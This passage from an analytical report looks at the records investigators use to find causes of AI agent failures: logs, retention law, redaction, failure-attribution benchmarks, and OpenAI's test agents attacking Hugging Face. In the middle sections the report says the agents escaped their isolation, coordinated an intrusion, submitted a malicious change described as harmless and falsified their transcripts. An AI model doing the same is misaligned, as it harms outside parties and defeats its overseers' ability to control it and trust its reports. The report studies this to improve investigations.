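| Messages to and from tools while in transit | A network recorder running at the time |
| Working memory of the computer that runs the agent | A prompt copy, and better tools for reading it than now exist |
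| Logs of requests and replies | Logging that someone had switched on |
| Document stores that the agent searches | A dated copy, because the contents keep changing |
| Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its notes | A scaffold that records them |
| The model | Access through whoever holds it, usually the developer |
| Training data and the history of the model's training | Access through the original developer |

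Investigators also have different levels of access. The developer can examine the model and its training data, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call white-box access. A hospital that uses someone else's model has grey-box access, meaning it can examine its own logs, instructions and databases but not the inside of the model. An outside regulator may begin with black-box access, meaning it can examine only the system's inputs and outputs.

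In one invented example, three parties examine an AI financial adviser that has started steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the agent can show, with medium confidence, that a suspect document in its database doesn't produce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show that the agent behaved harmfully, but can't tell whether the fault was in the model or its inputs. It also can't test the original model, because the developer has updated it by then.

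Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model, settings and stored documents that produced it. If a developer supplied such a link with each reply, the hospital would no longer have to trust that the model's name still referred to the same model. They describe their procedure as a first attempt and have not yet evaluated it across real investigations.

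They also observe that the most durable evidence often explains the most and is the hardest for the affected organisation to get. This fits poisoned training data better than it fits the hospital order. To find out whether the date of the stock figure reached the model, an analyst needs the model's complete input, which is near the top of the table. The hospital can save that input without the developer's help, but if it doesn't, the evidence is probably gone for good. The next stock count will also replace the figure of 40 in the database.

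Organisations often discover too late that they don't have the logs they expected. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who investigates unapproved use of AI tools by staff, describes companies that looked for their logs for three days before admitting that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the first to disappear. Kuan told Help Net Security that after OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could retrieve only some of the logs. A hospital could test its record-keeping by trying to reconstruct the decision behind an ordinary order from last month.

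### How long organisations keep records

Developers' retention periods vary and change often. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for businesses that built its models into their own software let it keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, mainly to look for abuse. Approved customers could get a zero-retention contract, under which OpenAI generally kept neither.

A hospital might want such a contract to protect its patients, but it would have no second copy if its own recorder failed. It could also lose the original reasoning text, which some developers don't show to customers. Before signing, the hospital should find out whether it can save that text itself or the developer would preserve it after an incident.

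The law can require a company to keep records it would normally delete. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. The order lasted until September. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because it had stored none of their data.

The European Union's AI Act will also require some organisations to keep logs. According to Help Net Security, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after release and monitor its operation. Providers must keep them for at least six months under Article 19, as must organisations that use the systems under Article 26, though other laws may require longer.

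These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
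| Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

The EU AI Act will help human-factors analysts less than they might hope. Its logging requirements in Article 12 apply only to high-risk systems. A system that decides who receives healthcare benefits counts as high-risk, but one that orders boxes of supplies probably doesn't. Article 12 lists which fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't specifically require reasoning text, a hash chain or a witness.

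Six months is also short for some investigations. The hospital would notice a shortage within days, but a rejected job applicant might not learn for a year that an AI system had treated similar applicants differently.

Two standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). Its European counterpart, *prEN 18229-1*, was at an earlier stage, and CEN-CENELEC lists its planned publication date as 30 May 2027. The first standard the European Commission recognised under the AI Act covers quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), so it doesn't settle what a log should contain.

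According to VDE's summary, an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for log entries during routine operation, when automatic checks run and when people intervene. An entry about an error would include the error's code and severity, any retries, who received a warning and how the system recovered. The hospital agent's mistake produced no error code, but the entries on human oversight could show what the manager did with the postponed order.

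The draft also says organisations should store for the long term only the logs that the law or a regulator requires, and should decide who may read, write or delete each log. These rules are sensible for protecting privacy, but they would leave fewer records for an analyst looking for patterns across several years of near misses.

### What redaction can remove

The model's complete input may include patients' names, staff messages and contract prices. As Chan and colleagues note, an organisation that runs an agent can see these inputs but may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy. The usual compromise is to redact sensitive details and keep the rest.

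Redaction can destroy the evidence an analyst needs. Dates can help identify a patient, so a hospital might have its software remove every date from its logs, including the date of the stock count. If the software left no mark, the analyst would conclude that the date never reached the model and might repair the wrong part of the system. Replacing each date with the word "date" would avoid this mistake, and replacing it with a relative date such as "three days before this run" would preserve nearly everything the analyst needs.

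The software should replace each person's name with a unique code and use that code throughout the record. An analyst can then see, for example, that one storeroom worker sent three warnings. If the software replaced every name with "person", the analyst couldn't tell whether the warnings came from one worker or three.

Redaction also makes replay less reliable, because a model may respond differently to a redacted input. An analyst who reruns the order without the date is studying a different decision from the one the model originally made.

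*halo-record* stores a hash and a summary of an action's inputs, never the raw inputs, after searching for common patterns of passwords and personal data. Pattern matching can recognise a phone number but may miss a remark such as "the patient in the corner bed". Like NovaFabric's fingerprints, the hash can only be used to verify a copy that someone kept elsewhere.

Hashing doesn't guarantee privacy, because anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. If a hospital hashed a six-digit patient number by itself, a computer could try all one million possibilities almost instantly. Mixing a long secret random value into each hash prevents this.

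A hash chain also conflicts with data-protection law. People in the EU can sometimes require an organisation to erase their personal data, but changing an old entry breaks the chain. The hospital can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only a hash of the text and the secret value in the chain. It can then erase both the text and the secret value without breaking the chain. The analyst will still know that text is missing and when the recorder wrote it.

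The hospital could also keep the unredacted text in encrypted storage for a limited time and give analysts a redacted copy for everyday work. After an accident, two people from different departments might have to agree before anyone opened the original.

Whoever publishes an investigation should explain what redaction removed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face hack with an outside researcher. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states on its first page that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This tells readers what the investigators are vouching for, though readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement.

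### The example of cockpit voice recordings

Cockpit microphones record what pilots say, and the law limits who can listen. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, can't release a cockpit voice recording to the public. It publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. In a lawsuit, a judge can let one side obtain the recording only after reviewing it privately and deciding that a fair trial requires it. The aviation regulator's rules bar it from using the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

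The privacy at stake is that of the people around the AI agent, since current law gives the agent none of its own. The hospital's log would show that a manager had 200 decisions to review that morning, and perhaps that the manager approved most of them within seconds. An analyst would conclude that the workload was impossible, but an employer might treat the same record as grounds for dismissal. Managers who expect that reaction from their employer may discuss difficult orders by phone, leaving no record in the log.

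Companies have a similar reason to record less. Wityak told Help Net Security that some organisations had documented the need for certain safeguards but never introduced them, which hurt them with regulators and insurers. Wityak still advises companies to keep writing things down, including the reasons for any delay. They might accept this advice more readily if the law limited how others could use their safety records.

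But copying the aviation rules exactly would restrict access to AI logs too much. After an air crash, investigators also have the wreckage, the flight data and radar records. An AI system's log may be the only evidence that it treated someone unfairly. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs access to the part of the log that concerns the application. A rule for AI logs could give people that access while preventing employers from using the rest to discipline staff for honest mistakes.

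## Can analysts find causes from the records?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI each investigated the break-in using different records, so the case gives a rough idea of how much each kind of record can explain.

### One intrusion, three investigations

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. METR later counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

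Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company could not tell which model the attacker was using. It had its own platform logs and, while stopping the intrusion, recovered more from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

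An analyst reading one action a minute would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read that log once. Hugging Face used language models to read it instead and reconstructed the events in hours. The safety filters on the first models it tried blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

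Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. The guess was reasonable, since the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests. But the recovered logs consisted of commands and submitted answers, and OpenAI had the agents' reasoning text.

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, including the full reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. The team found a different motive. Within hours, the agents had found an unauthorised way to get correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked.

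OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had. In human-factors terms, they had misunderstood their situation, and hundreds of them acted on the same false belief. An analyst with only the list of commands would have had little chance of discovering that belief.

OpenAI looked further back, at the test and at how it had trained the models. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

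(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more time to work. It had trained the main model to be persistent, and some training tasks had rewarded agents for using tools and channels that nobody had meant them to use. Staff decisions also mattered. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

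| Investigator | Main records | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Platform logs; commands and answers from an outside computer | The agents wanted to steal the answers |
| METR | Reasoning text; messages between agents | The agents wanted to learn how a scoring program worked, and were wrong about what it checked |
| OpenAI | Test results, training runs and security alerts, as well as reasoning text | Unsolvable tasks, persistence, messages from other agents, and habits rewarded in training |

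Most of these explanations are compatible, and each suggests a different fix, but the accounts disagree about the motive. OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the attack as an attempt to get the answers. METR's account of the motive seems better supported because it draws on what the agents wrote as they decided to join.

Other evidence gives some support to the idea that unsolvable tasks matter. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. But hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and longer work made agents more likely to join the message board, so analysts can't use OpenAI's figures to separate the effect of unsolvable tasks from the effect of longer work.

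### What the investigators didn't have

METR's records had gaps even though its access was unusually good. The first set of about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A later search for any agent that had used the message board raised the coverage to over 90%. METR learned only after this second search that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

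METR estimated how complete the larger set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more. A hospital could do the same by taking 100 orders from its supplier's records and looking for each one in the agent's log.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see the date, for example in a reply from a website. A scaffold that timestamped every action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

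Most importantly for finding causes, OpenAI had shut down the main model and locked it away, for good security reasons, so METR couldn't question copies of it or rerun its decisions. METR could read why agents said they had joined the attack, but couldn't test whether they would have joined without, say, the false belief about the scoring program.

### Finding the decisive error

Researchers have turned a simpler version of the investigator's job into a standard test. They give a language model the log of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure.

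*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known collection of such logs. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The researchers call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

Suppose the hospital agent writes "40 boxes in stock" in its notes at step 6 and postpones the order at step 9. Correcting either step would prevent the shortage, so the rule selects step 6. Shah's replay tool, which looks for the last step where deciding again could still change the outcome, would probably select step 9. Both choices are valid, but two analysts who used different rules would seem to disagree about the cause.

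Three experts labelled the failures, mostly by reading. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They disagreed about some of the uncertain cases and settled these by discussion.

The language models did much worse. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step 14.2%. Some methods did worse than guessing. The models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

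Some of the models' apparent mistakes may also have been reasonable answers. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined the Who&When labels and found that uncertainty about the correct answer accounted for much of the disagreement between the models and the labels. In some logs, the agents had tried several strategies, and more than one step could reasonably be blamed for the failure.

Real logs often contain many errors. *CatchBench* (2026) describes TRAIL, a 2025 collection in which people marked 841 errors in 148 runs, nearly six per run. TRAIL scores a model on finding each error's type, its location, and both together. MAST, also from 2025, classifies the failures in a complete run. For the newer AgentProcessBench collection, people labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, with 89.1% agreement. Judging whether a step is wrong may be easier than judging which wrong step mattered, but simple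 agreement can mislead, as it did with the 149-code version of HFACS.

Models seem better at naming the kind of failure than at finding the step where it occurred. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best of four automated judges reached a kappa of 0.76 against human category labels. The trained analysts who classified disruptions in trauma care scored in the same range, although the events were very different.

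### Why newer scores are hard to interpret

Labelling logs by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to insert errors deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers took successful runs, added one error to each, and kept only the runs that then failed. They therefore know which step caused each failure without relying on anyone's judgement.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses a language model only to convert the log into numbers, which a smaller program then uses to look for the faulty step. It was better than methods based on language models at finding the faulty step in Who&When, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. However, it relies partly on each step's position in the run, which can help locate an error without explaining it.

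One weakness of planted errors is that they can leave traces that natural errors don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested this on AFTraj, a collection of both kinds. A simple program that read one turn at a time, and so couldn't follow how an error spread, did as well overall as GPT-4.1. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors but worse on the natural ones.

The same researchers looked at models trained on the labels from Who&When Pro. These models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points on one agent's runs. They had learned to detect where that agent's reasoning text stopped. Their scores fell by up to 99 points when the researchers added more reasoning after that place.

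Other researchers have started to correct for these problems. *BLADE* (2026) removes information that would reveal where someone planted an error, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. Until these precautions are standard, a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a method would find the cause of a real accident.

Even a correct answer, such as "step 9", may not tell an analyst enough. *CoLFA* (2026) points out that an error can become visible at one step when the decisive mistake happened earlier, in another agent's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example much like the hospital order, in which out-of-date information leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent carries out the plan faithfully, and a check catches the problem late.

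The cause may lie in the test or the surrounding software, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking both before blaming the agent. A broken tool or an impossible task can make correct actions look like mistakes. Anyone who followed this advice with ExploitGym would have looked at the 198 unsolved tasks early on.

### What AI readers save, and what they miss

METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. If they averaged only 2 million, the whole set would contain about 2 billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need around 65 working years to read it. METR spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It believes the investigation would otherwise have been infeasible in the time available.

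The readers made mistakes that METR thinks a careful person would mostly have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and a later search designed to find them still missed some. The readers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often didn't highlight the most important findings, so checking their work became a large job.

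An analyst can estimate how many cases an automated reader misses by testing it on cases that people have already found. AISI did this with the monitor it used to search for cheating. Suppose people find 40 errors in a set of hospital logs, and a language model finds 50, including 30 of the people's 40, or 75%. If the model also finds 75% of all the errors, there are 50/0.75 ≈ 67 in total. The people and the model found 60 between them, so both missed about seven.

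This calculation assumes that errors that are hard for people to find are no harder than average for the model. If both tend to find the obvious errors, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If both always overlook old dates, those errors won't affect any of the numbers, so the analyst will have no sign that they exist.

The risk is greatest when the reader and the subject are the same model. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the attackers. METR's readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to check the summary, suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the incident was,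 because the other agents had approved the change.

METR saw no sign that its readers were lying, but couldn't rule it out. For a hospital, the more likely problem is that a reader built on the same model as the ordering agent would miss the old date too. A model from another developer might do better, although developers train on much of the same text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that combining several automated readers doesn't by itself make their conclusions reliable. The scaffold's calculation of each figure's age would be a useful check because the agent's reasoning can't influence it.

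### Hindsight and fluent explanations

Analysts are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that something was easier to foresee than it was once you know how it turned out. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) include among their basic premises for research on error that knowing the outcome biases judgements about how people reached it. They add that the quality of a decision is only loosely connected to its result.

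An analyst who knows that the boxes ran out will go straight to the date of the stock figure, which was one detail among thousands in the agent's context. Or suppose the agent assumed that somebody had restocked the shelves on Tuesday, which is true in 19 weeks out of 20. The assumption looks careless to an analyst who sees only the week when it was wrong. To judge it fairly, the analyst would also need records from the other 19 weeks.

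In tests such as Who&When, the model judges each log with hindsight. Every log comes from a failed run, and the model has to name the step where the decisive error occurred, so it will always name one. In half of the experiments, it also received the correct answer to the original task.

AI readers offer a new way to measure hindsight bias. A person who has heard about the shortage can't forget it, but an analyst can give some copies of a model the log up to the moment of the decision, and other copies the whole log with the outcome. If 20 of 100 copies criticise the decision without knowing the outcome, and 80 of 100 criticise it when they do know, most of the criticism in the second group comes from hindsight or from later information. Human analysts could get some of the same benefit by reading failed and successful runs mixed together, with the results hidden.

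A fluent explanation can mislead an analyst even without hindsight. Hugging Face's theory about stolen answers fitted every action in its log, and nothing in the log would have led anyone to look for a false belief about a scoring program. Language models can quickly produce many explanations like this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that the record should distinguish causes that an automated reader proposed from those that a person has approved, and that the verdict should be "unresolved" if the evidence can't separate the plausible causes.

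The best check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the result changes, as in the replays of the hospital order. *DoVer* takes this approach, arguing that labels based on reading are too uncertain. Its system treats each explanation of a failure as a hypothesis, changes the run to test it and continues from that point.

OpenAI did something similar after the intrusion. It built a test to measure how often models attack the systems around them during ExploitGym, then gave the models the scaffold and standing instructions that its customers' agents use. In preliminary experiments, the attack rate fell more than 100-fold in some cases. This is strong evidence that the models' surroundings affected how often they attacked, whatever habits they had picked up in training.

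But OpenAI changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. Testing each one alone would help. A similar experiment could address the question that OpenAI's figures left open by giving some agents only solvable tasks and others the usual mixture, and letting both groups work for the same time.

### Do records make human-factors methods faster?

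Scott McLean complained that most human-factors methods take a long time and produce a static picture. The Hugging Face case suggests that good records can help with both problems.

Collecting and sorting the evidence took hours at Hugging Face, but METR's fuller account took four weeks from its first visit to publication, including three rounds of requests for data and review by OpenAI. The records also let METR plot how many messages of each kind the agents sent each hour, and when each agent joined. One agent that coordinated much of the work gave out about 20% of all assignments on 9 July. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5% as others took over, so a diagram of who was in charge would have been out of date within two days.

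That example also supports McLean's other point, that methods which assume a fixed hierarchy may not suit such systems. Analysts would need methods that allow for changes in the group's structure, such as redrawing the network of messages for each hour.

METR's investigators were AI researchers and didn't use an established human-factors method. A search found no studies in which human-factors analysts worked from an AI system's records of itself. The MILTON workshops used human-factors methods but had no records to work from. The failure tests do use records, but they don't involve human-factors analysts. Nobody seems to have measured whether these analysts would find the right causes, or which records would help them most.

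### An experiment with analysts

A fairly small experiment could measure this. Researchers would build a simulated hospital, produce postponed orders with known causes, and ask human-factors analysts to explain them. The four explanations of the original order make a good starting set:

| Cause | How to produce it | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The database sends no date | Remove the date from the database's reply | With the date restored there, the agent orders |
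| The scaffold drops the date | Have the scaffold delete the date | With the scaffold repaired, the agent orders |
| The model doesn't use the date | Collect natural failures in which the date reached the model | Changing the date makes no difference over 100 reruns |
| The model assumes a restocking | Add a note that staff usually restock on Tuesdays | With the note removed, the agent orders |

The third cause is hard to plant, so the researchers would have to wait for it to occur. The set would then have the advantage of including natural errors as well as planted ones. The researchers should vary the items, the wording and the position of the error so that analysts can't learn to recognise the planted cases. They should also include sensible decisions to see how often analysts find a fault where there isn't one.

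Each analyst would get one of four sets of records for each case:

- the automatic log;
- the log and the reasoning text;
- the log, the reasoning text and a self-report;
- all of these, and the ability to rerun the decision with changes.

Suppose 24 analysts each examine 20 cases, five with each set of records. The researchers rotate the sets so that six analysts see each combination of case and records. This gives 120 answers for each set. If analysts were right 50% of the time with the log alone and 70% with the reasoning text as well, the standard error of the difference would be

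√(0.5 × 0.5/120 + 0.7 × 0.3/120) ≈ 0.06

so a gap of 20 percentage points would stand out clearly. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because the same analysts and cases appear many times. At half an hour per case, roughly what the Who&When experts needed, the analysts would work for 240 hours in total. That is less than one reading of the Hugging Face log.

The researchers should measure agreement separately from accuracy. If four of the six analysts choose one cause and two choose another, 7 of the 15 possible pairs agree, or 47%. But suppose the scaffold removes the date from a stock figure, and the agent writes in its self-report that it took the figure to be up to date. If all six analysts conclude that the model ignored the date, they agree perfectly on the wrong cause. If self-reports raised agreement without raising accuracy, a hospital would be better off withholding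 them until its analysts had formed their own view.

Language models, including copies of the model that made the errors, could examine the same cases. If those copies missed the third cause more often than other models did, that would be direct evidence of a shared blind spot.

Some cases will have more than one defensible cause, as the Who&When labels show, so the researchers could also ask each analyst for one repair, make that change to the simulated hospital, and run it on new orders. If one analyst blames the database and another blames the agent's instructions, both of their repairs might prevent the next shortage, while telling the agent to be more careful might not.
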